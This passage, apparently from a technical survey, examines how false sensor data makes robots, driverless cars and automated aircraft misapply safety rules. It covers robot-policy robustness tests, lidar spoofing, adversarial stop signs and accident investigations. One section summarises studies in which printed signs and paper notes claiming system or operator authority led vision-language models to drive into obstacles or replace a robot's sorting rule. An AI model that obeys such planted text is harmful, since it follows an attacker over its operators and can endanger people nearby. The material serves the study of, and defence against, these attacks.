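| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

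The first three models did no worse with all their proprioception missing than with a tenth of it missing. If they can work without the hand position, noise in the reading they receive should not matter much, unless a false position harms their performance more than a zero does. LIBERO-RIG counts against that possibility, at least for π0.5, whose movements hardly changed when it received false positions. The noise in LIBERO-MOR therefore probably also disturbed how the arm moved, as noise did when Cui and colleagues added it to the controller. The LIBERO-MOR paper describes the noise as a change to the policy's input, but it lists the injection point as "state" for this noise and "sensor" for missing proprioception. Inspecting the test code could show whether the noise also disturbed the arm directly.

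OpenVLA-OFT tolerated random and frozen hand positions in Cui and colleagues' study, but its performance collapsed without proprioception in Chen and colleagues' study. One possible explanation is the gripper reading, which indicates how far the fingers are open. Cui and colleagues left it intact, while Chen and colleagues may have set it to zero along with everything else.

### When false data is worse than none

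Some models do depend on proprioception, even if the arm itself moves correctly. In *PredVLA*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) built a very small controller that predicts its camera and joint-sensor readings. It uses the differences between the predicted and actual readings to correct its internal state, and the readings affect its movements only through these corrections.

The researchers replaced some recent readings with readings from an unrelated attempt. Replacing half the visual data reduced success by less than 5 points on each of the three groups of shorter tasks. Replacing a quarter of the proprioception reduced it by 5.7 points on Spatial, 4.4 on Goal and 49.7 on Object. OpenVLA-OFT had tolerated completely false hand positions, so the difference here probably comes from the model's design.

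Sawada and Kasahara also switched the corrections off, so that the robot moved without using its camera or joint sensors. On LIBERO Object, this reduced success by only 12.2 points. A controller with a quarter of its proprioception replaced therefore did much worse than one with no sensor data. In such a case, discarding all the readings would be safer than using a mixture of true and false ones.

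Without any sensor data, the robot still completed 74% to 79% of the shorter tasks and 28% of the long ones. It had evidently learned movements that work from most of LIBERO's starting positions. So if a model in the other experiments keeps its score when researchers damage its camera, it may be good at reading damaged pictures, or the task may hardly require pictures.

### Noise, blur and fog

Fu and colleagues studied damaged pictures in more detail, applying up to 19 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, simulated weather and compression, at levels 3 to 5 of a standard five-level scale. They compared four models from other research groups with a fifth, also called StableVLA, which is their own modification of VLA-Adapter. It adds a filter that suppresses visual features that don't vary together with others, on the assumption that they are noise. None of the models had trained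 on these corruptions. The table gives average success over the four groups of tasks and all the corruptions.

| Model | Clean pictures | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.8% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2% | 76.9% | 58.3% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 58.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 87.2% | 78.9% | 62.7% |
| StableVLA | 96.7% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 67.4% |

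Four of the models perform almost equally well on clean pictures, but at level 5 the best of them succeeds far more often than the worst. The gap between StableVLA and π0.5 is small, and at level 3 it is partly due to an apparent misprint. The detailed results give π0.5 a score of 8.2% for brightened pictures on LIBERO Goal, even though it scored about 97% at the two harsher levels. If the true figure is 98.2%, its average at level 3 is 88.4%.

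The averages also hide large differences between types of damage. These are the results for LIBERO Object at levels 3, 4 and 5.

| Corruption | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 96 / 95 / 93% | 99 / 99 / 99% | 99 / 98 / 99% | 98 / 99 / 98% |
| Fog | 94 / 86 / 59% | 98 / 99 / 97% | 63 / 12 / 0% | 100 / 100 / 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 89 / 56 / 21% | 98 / 98 / 58% | 97 / 54 / 0% | 95 / 85 / 65% |
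| Motion blur | 57 / 21 / 4% | 96 / 78 / 35% | 12 / 0 / 0% | 98 / 72 / 27% |
| Gaussian blur | 53 / 35 / 5% | 89 / 10 / 0% | 28 / 0 / 0% | 84 / 45 / 2% |

Brightening the images did almost no harm, but strong Gaussian blur made every model fail. The decline was often sudden. π0.5 succeeded in 89% of attempts at one level of blur and 10% at the next, so a test at the milder level would not have revealed the collapse. In a separate study, Chen and colleagues also found that the strongest blur reduced the success rates of both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT to 2% or less, which makes the result more credible.

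### Oil on the lens of a real robot

The LIBERO-RIG, LIBERO-MOR and PredVLA experiments all took place in simulation. Fu and colleagues also tested three models on a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up objects, throw a small basketball, pour water and pack a doll into a box. They added noise or blur to the pictures digitally, and in separate trials smeared oil on the camera lens or put a plastic cover over it. Each model made ten attempts per task in each condition. Averaged over the four tasks, the published figures give these success rates:

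| Condition | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 82.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Digital noise | 20.8% | 7.6% | 33.3% |
| Digital blur | 56.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Oil on the lens | 62.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Plastic cover | 52.5% | 20.0% | 47.5% |

StableVLA's success fell the least, as the paper emphasises, but it also started lower than π0.5's, and π0.5 completed at least as many tasks in every condition except noise. Each model had only 40 attempts with oil and 40 with the cover, so the differences in those two conditions are too small to establish which model is better.

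Damaged images also caused failures on the real robot, but the order of harm between noise and blur was reversed. In simulation, π0.5 averaged 85% success with level 4 Gaussian noise and 24% with level 4 defocus blur. On the real robot, noise at levels 2 to 4 did much more harm than defocus blur at levels 3 to 5. A developer who used the simulated results to decide which fault to protect against first would have chosen the wrong one for this robot.

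### Flipped bits in the network

The faults described so far distort what a policy receives or how the arm moves. A memory fault can also change the policy itself, because the computer stores the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, in memory. A corrupted weight affects every later decision until someone reloads the network, whereas driving software may soon replace a corrupted distance value. The same network contains the learned rule and the robot's model of its situation, so a corrupted weight can change both.

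*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests such faults in robot policies and finds that the damage is concentrated in the action expert, the part of the network that produces movements. Policies that generate a movement by gradually refining random noise, a method called flow matching, needed more deliberately chosen flips before they failed.

The damage depends heavily on which bits are flipped. The paper cites earlier work on image classifiers in which Rakin and colleagues ruined a network with 11 to 17 carefully selected flips, while hundreds of random flips did little. Jha and colleagues found a similar contrast between random and selected faults in driving software. Tests with chosen flips therefore greatly overstate the risk from accidental flips.

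### Failed tasks and broken rules

The LIBERO experiments score each attempt only by whether the robot completed the task, so they don't measure violations of safety rules. A robot that stops harmlessly and one that sweeps a bottle off the table both count as failures, while a robot that hits something on the way and then completes the task counts as a success. The results show that false sensor data makes learned policies fail, but not how often it makes them dangerous.

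Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed ASIMOV, a benchmark for written safety rules. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains that models answer safety questions about texts and pictures, and their score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses the benchmark to compare "constitutions", or lists of written rules for a robot. Automatically amending one constitution raised a model's agreement with the benchmark's safety judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a newer version that adds generated videos, more scenarios from real injury reports, and questions about a robot's physical limits.

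These tests measure whether a model can judge a situation, which it must do to follow a safety rule, but they don't measure whether it acts safely. They also don't separate the causes of a wrong answer. A model that calls a dangerous scene safe may have missed a knife in the picture or failed to understand why the knife matters. Tests that describe the scene in words avoid this ambiguity because they don't test perception. *SafeMind* (2025) criticizes two other safety benchmarks for using only text, which misses risks that depend on what a robot sees.

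*HEAL* (2025) approaches the problem through perception. It studies language models that plan a robot's actions and hallucinate, producing plans that refer to things that aren't there. The researchers elicit these hallucinations by changing the prompts of an existing benchmark so that the task no longer matches the scene. As examples of possible harms, the paper warns that a robot with such a plan might press buttons on a bare wall or put sharp utensils in the wrong place. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, likewise treats hallucinated scenes and rule violations as separate kinds of failure.

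To connect the two, an experiment would have to give a robot the same written rule with a true and a false view of the same scene, then count how often it breaks the rule in each:

effect of false perception = P(violation | false view) − P(violation | true view)

For example, the rule might be "never leave a knife within a child's reach", and glare in the false view might hide the child. If the robot also did the task without the written rule, researchers could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of perception, much as Taiwo and Ekechi did with their stop rules.

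## Experiments in which someone distorts the sensors on purpose

Most of the errors described so far arise by accident, or imitate accidents in a test. An attacker can cause the same errors deliberately, which makes them much more likely to do harm. A random fault can strike at any moment, and most moments are harmless, so its chance of causing harm is an average. An attacker picks the error and the moment. For a well-informed attacker who can produce any error f in a set F, the relevant figure is the highest probability of harm in that set:

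P(harm | attack) = max P(harm | f), for f in F

This helps explain why the faults that Jha and colleagues selected were so much more dangerous than the ones they injected at random.

An attacker can also make an error persist from image to image. Independent random misses almost never produce a gap of 24 images, the shortest that led to a crash in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulator. Someone who can hide a car in 99% of images has about a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) of hiding it in 24 in a row. Adding a second sensor may not help if one altered object defeats both detectors (a common-cause failure), because their low joint miss rate depends on their failing independently. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) assumes that one such object may mislead several lidars at once, but that an attacker's laser can reach only one.

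Attackers still need to know something about their target. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers added false points to a lidar's data without tailoring them to Baidu's driving software. The software never detected an obstacle, partly because a real car produces many more points than the researchers added, and over a wider angle.

### Altered road signs

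An adversarial object is one that someone has altered so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the best-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They had full access to a particular network and designed the pattern to make that network classify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The network did so in all 15 photographs taken from different distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot in a car moving at up to 20 mph. It classified the unaltered sign correctly every time.

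A car using this network would still have the rule "stop at a stop sign", but it would fail to apply the rule because its situation model would contain a speed limit sign instead. However, no car in the experiment acted on the network's output, and the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped the images partly at random, the network gave the intended wrong label about 70% of the time.

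A real car first has to find the sign in the whole picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos. Both recognised the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, possibly because detectors frame a sign imprecisely, which disrupts the pattern. The test was not an exact replication, because the stickers were designed to fool a different network, but it showed that the attack did not carry over to these detectors. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

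Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods of hiding signs on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the attack patterns on public networks. Of 30 combinations of method, network, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, both with stop signs and the same car model. This success rate of 6.7% compares with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar systems.

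Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason. Three of the four models, after detecting a sign for one second, remembered it for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has n independent chances and the attack works on each with probability p, then

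P(real sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

P(fake sign registers) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 50% and five chances, these probabilities are 3.1% and 96.9%. The memory that prevents missed stops would therefore make false stops easier to cause.

However, memory cannot fully explain the results. The car model that the attacks defeated had this memory for stop signs, while the one model without it resisted all six attacks. Patterns designed for public networks may not work on the networks in these cars. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine and measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver, not whether it would have stopped.

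### False signals to lidar and positioning

Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. Spoofing a lidar can make a robot detect a ghost object and stop unnecessarily, or miss a real object and fail to stop.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested both on a private road. A roadside device aimed laser light at the lidar on an approaching car while a person stood near the lane. The researchers also tried a modified attack on a second lidar, which checks whether returning light is its own. The table gives the results at 60 km/h. At that speed, the car needs about 20 m to brake, in addition to the distance it covers before it reacts.

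| Distance to the person | First lidar: detected without attack | First lidar: hidden by attack | Second lidar: detected without attack | Second lidar: hidden by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |

With the first lidar, the attack hid the person almost completely until it was too late to brake. With the second, the detector missed the person at 20–30 m about half the time with or without the attack, so these figures show no effect at that distance.

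Driving software did not control the car in these runs. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle that drove itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. When the researchers created a ghost wall instead, the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The attacks changed only the lidar data, not the vehicle's rule for obstacles.

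No test run had driving software in control at road speed, so a high-speed crash is plausible but undemonstrated. The equipment was expensive, and according to the paper, robotaxi companies may have their own countermeasures. According to *SoK* (2025), a review that traces sensor attacks through to their consequences, erasing an object from lidar data leads to a collision only under certain conditions. For example, the software must rely on the lidar more than on its other sensors, and the attack must continue with little interruption.

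Lidar spoofing can also corrupt a robot's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. Such an attack could lead a robot into an area that its rules forbid, even though the rules themselves are unchanged.

In the simulations of *AD²* (2026), interfering with only some of the camera frames significantly degraded the driving of networks that turn images directly into commands. The paper also proposes a detector for such interference. To evade it, an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce amid background noise.

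### Text that a robot takes as an instruction

Some robots plan their actions with a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets pictures and text together. The model can also read any writing in view, including a sign left by an attacker.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a printed sign telling a small robot car to go on could make an AI model order it forward while another vehicle blocked its way. They photographed the scene from the car's position in varying light, with and without the sign. OpenAI's GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 4% of tests without a sign, 88% with the sign on the other vehicle and 93% with the sign nearby. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%.

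In one test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. The sign was really there, and the camera distorted nothing. The rule against driving into obstacles was also unchanged, but the model relied on the sign's false statement when it applied the rule. The same happened in a simulated emergency landing. A drone that otherwise always chose the clear roof landed on one covered in debris in 92% of runs when a sign there labeled it safe.

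Burbano and colleagues had optimised the wording and appearance of these signs, and some plainer signs failed to make a driving model go while pedestrians were crossing.

Text can also replace the rule itself. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Each photograph of the table included a paper note. Across 20 misleading notes, the attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. Notes worded as if they had the authority of the system, an operator or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and 63% to 80% with Gemini, depending on the command.

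The attacks worked more often when the command spelled out the sorting rule than when it only named the right basket (32% against 19% for GPT-4o, and 41% against 21% for Gemini). Notes that announced a new sorting rule worked only when the command had stated a rule they could replace.

In the notation used earlier, a note that falsely declares a basket out of service changes the situation model ŝ, while a note with a new sorting rule replaces R. Sharper vision would not prevent either change. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning referred to the note.

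Qwen was apparently better than Gemini and GPT-4o at rejecting the notes, and did not merely overlook them. It explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or about 345 trials, and obeyed it in about 90 other trials. It therefore complied in roughly 21% of the trials in which it mentioned the note, compared with about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. These figures, which come from the paper, contradict its claims that Qwen's low rate was due to inattention and that Qwen always complied when its reasoning mentioned the note.

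No robot moved in these trials, misplacing a banana breaks no safety rule, and newer models may respond differently. But telling a robot to ignore all text would also be dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model turned right because of a misleading advertisement in an edited street scene, but drove past a "Road Closed" sign.

Text can also mislead a robot without giving any instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading labels reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. If someone labelled a bottle of pills as sweets, a robot might misclassify it, as with the stop sign, and pick it up despite having an intact rule against handling medicine.

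### Attacks outside research

No publicly confirmed attack outside research appears to have made a robot misapply a safety rule and cause harm. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an attacker can remove a sign or switch off a laser afterward and leave the robot's sensors in working order.

The closest cases involve satellite positioning. Armies jam and spoof GPS signals to misdirect weapons, and the interference also affects civilian traffic. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), which carries a BBC investigation, describes a British military aircraft over Estonia that suddenly reported a position 300 km away in Russia. More than 100 passenger aircraft in the area broadcast false positions the same day, which independent faults would almost never cause. When a light aircraft lost its navigation and autopilot near the border between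 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the pilot first suspected a fault, but several airlines were reporting the same problem.

Aircraft also carry a system that warns the crew when the ground is too close. A false position can make the system misapply this rule, and according to El Mostrador, spoofing may force pilots to ignore the warnings or switch them off. This is a case of a robot misapplying its rule only if a warning system counts as a robot, since the crew still decides what the aircraft does. Crews also remained in control of the more than 1,100 ships whose navigation systems failed or gave false positions in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026. According to Antena 3's *Bruiajul GPS-ului devine o armă de război*, the interference forced some tankers to change course or stop.

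Military drones have no crew on board to notice a false GPS position. OKO.press' *Elektroniczne ataki z Królewca. „Spoofing GPS” to nowa forma hybrydowej agresji Kremla* reports that Russian spoofing probably sent Ukrainian attack drones into the airspace of Finland and the Baltic states. If so, the drones acted on a false position, but the error affected their navigation and not a safety rule.

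## Accident investigations: automated aircraft controls and driverless cars

Aircraft and driverless cars usually record their sensor readings and many of their software's decisions. After an accident, investigators can use these records to reconstruct the machine's situation model. They can then compare the command the rule produced, R(ŝ), with the command it would have produced if the model had been accurate, R(s), as was done for Schiaparelli. The table shows how far this comparison is possible in five cases.

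| Case | Rule | False belief | Response to an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Lower the nose if the wing is about to stall | The wing is about to stall | None needed |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Lower the nose if it is too high | The nose is too high | None needed |
| JetBlue 1230, 2025 | Hold the altitude | Not established | Level flight |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Slow down or steer away if an object's path crosses the car's | The object is standing still or moving along the next lane | Braking in time |
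| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Pull over after a side impact | The impact was from the side | Probably staying put |

### Qantas 72: two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

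A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To prevent this, the A330's flight computers lower the nose when the angle exceeds a limit. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), shows that the true angle was about 2.3 degrees, far from a stall, but the computers were using a value of 26 degrees.

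The error came from one of three data units that each supplied a value for the angle. The other two worked normally, and the computers had a filter for this kind of fault. The computers usually averaged the readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading strayed too far from the median of all three, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They rejected the faulty unit if the deviation lasted longer than one second; otherwise, they went back to averaging and accepted the next readings without a check.

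The filter could handle a single spike, a permanent jump or a slow drift. It failed when unit 1 produced two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart:

1. The first spike appeared, and the computers held the angle at 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, so they did not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds the hold ended, while unit 1 was producing a second spike of 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged this with unit 2's correct reading: (50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees.
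4. The spike lasted for about another 0.4 seconds. The false value then fell only gradually, because the filter also limited how fast the angle could change.

Airbus put these values into a simulation, which reproduced the movement of the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that pitch an aircraft up or down. Of the 10 degrees of movement on the flight recorder, 4 came from the stall protection and 6 from a second rule, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

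A majority vote like Ferrell's would have worked on Qantas Flight 72, because two of the three units were right. But the computers used the majority only to detect a bad reading, not to choose the value they acted on. The median of the three angle-of-attack readings would have stayed at about 2.3 degrees throughout. Averaging the false reading of 50.6 degrees with a correct one gave a more plausible 26. The stall protection switches off when the angle in use is above 30 degrees, so it would have switched off at 50.6 but not at 26.

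Backup computers did not help either. Each flight computer calculates its commands in two separate channels. These sampled the false data at slightly different times and produced different results, so control passed to another computer. That computer used the same filter and data unit, and less than three minutes later it commanded a second, weaker pitch-down. The filter's flaw was a common-cause failure because it affected every computer that could take over.

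The ATSB concluded that the data unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, but could not determine why. Investigators thought that software error, vibration and interference from a nearby naval radio station were unlikely causes. They had too little evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck the unit's processor.

Airbus could repair the filter without knowing the trigger. According to the ATSB, the new software has no 1.2-second hold. It checks each unit for oscillating readings and, if it finds a problem, ignores that unit for the rest of the flight.

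### The 737 MAX: one sensor at a time

Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar rule but much less protection against a false reading. Its larger engines, mounted farther forward, made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated when the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

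On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's investigators found that a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor read about 15. MCAS, an automated flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down on both flights, although accurate readings would not have activated it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

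The false angle-of-attack reading on Qantas 72 lasted less than two seconds. On the 737 MAX it persisted, and MCAS could act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected its last movement. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely.

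Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. The software in the Mars lander Schiaparelli and the Moon lander HAKUTO-R failed to solve this problem. Disabling MCAS avoids having to choose between the sensors, and is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The software also limits how often and how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, which reduces the harm if both sensors are wrong.

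### JetBlue 1230: a fault without a known false belief

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to preliminary US findings published by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces official records. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which identifies one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers as the cause. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

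A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. In an alert also quoted by AeroInside, it told airlines that the weakness was in computers with one particular software version. Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes the weakness as a susceptibility to single high-energy particles flipping bits.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, Airbus tested various scenarios in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. An argument by elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete. SIDC also doubts that the Sun was responsible, because no burst of solar protons was under way that day, and considers a cosmic ray more likely. (It says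 that the Australian investigators thought a particle strike extremely unlikely on Qantas 72, but in fact they left that question open.)

BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as one of these computers took over from another. A particle strike could have led to the switchover, so the two accounts are compatible, but neither explains why the nose went down.

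The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in January 2026 that its investigation was ongoing, and it does not appear to have published a final report since. Its preliminary report calls the computer's software design a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, issued in July 2026, is equally cautious about the computer malfunction. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, and allege that the airline already knew of a recurring fault.

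Investigators cannot say whether this was a rule misapplication until they know which data changed. If a flipped bit corrupted the computer's estimate of the aircraft's state, the computer may have applied a sound rule to the wrong situation. If it corrupted a correctly calculated command to the elevators, the fault was in execution.

In November 2025, without waiting for an answer, regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight, because in the worst case the elevators could move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and airlines fixed many of them by going back to an earlier software version. Airbus reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US version of the order, estimates three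 hours of work per aircraft.

### Uber in Tempe: a new label and no history

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software processed those detections.

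| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
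| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so after most label changes it predicted that the object would stay where it was. The highway controllers described earlier had a similar problem with reappearing cars.

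The software also predicted the woman's path wrongly when it kept the same label for her, because the label was wrong. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Once it had enough positions to predict her movement, it therefore predicted that she would move parallel to the car, when she was walking across its path.

A correct label might not have been enough. The software assumed no particular destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross the road only if it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for people who cross outside a crosswalk. This was a functional insufficiency, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

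The recorded speeds show how much time an accurate prediction would have given the car. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 44.6 mph and was just under 50 m from the woman. Uber had limited the car's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, the braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the car needs about 42 m to stop:

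- 26 m while the braking increases to its maximum
- 16 m at maximum braking

So the car could still have stopped at that point, if it had reacted within about 0.4 seconds.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally predicted a collision. The prediction was correct, although the software still labelled the woman a bicycle. But another rule prevented it from braking hard. If avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It never braked as hard as it could just to reduce the force of a collision.

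The car was then about 22 m from the woman. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 20 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which might just have stopped it in time, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. In the notation used earlier, both R(ŝ) and R(s) were wrong at this point, so the crash involved a misapplied rule followed by a bad rule.

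Uber had introduced the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The wait reduced false stops but increased missed ones, and Uber relied on the operator to step in when the car failed to stop. But she had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. This finding is compatible with the analysis of the software, because the software left the car dependent on an operator who was too distracted to intervene in time.

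The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, but this was switched off while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

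After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong kind of impact

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by lawyers and one by engineering consultants.

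| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk while the taxi is accelerating away from a traffic light. |
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan intersect, but its software does not consider that they might collide. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her. |
| −2.0 | The taxi's tracker drops her, and from then on detects her only intermittently. |
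| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 m ahead. Braking now would avoid hitting her. |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering because something is occupying the road. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over. |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
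| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip by bringing the car gradually to a stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good. |

The software wrongly registered a side impact because it had misplaced the woman. It determined where something had hit the car from the object's tracked position just before the collision. By then it was tracking her only intermittently, and she was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar. The software's situation model also included no person under the car, even though her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

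Pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman does not state what the software would have done if it had recognised a frontal impact. A month later, Cruise recalled 950 cars because they could pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still, so staying still was evidently an available response. An error in the taxi's map also contributed to the decision to move, so identifying the type of impact correctly might not have been enough to keep the car still.

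The dragging ended because of a different rule, which slows the car to a stop if it cannot move as commanded. This rule used wheel speed, which the sensors measured correctly, and it worked even though the software never recognised that a person was the cause. Without this rule, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

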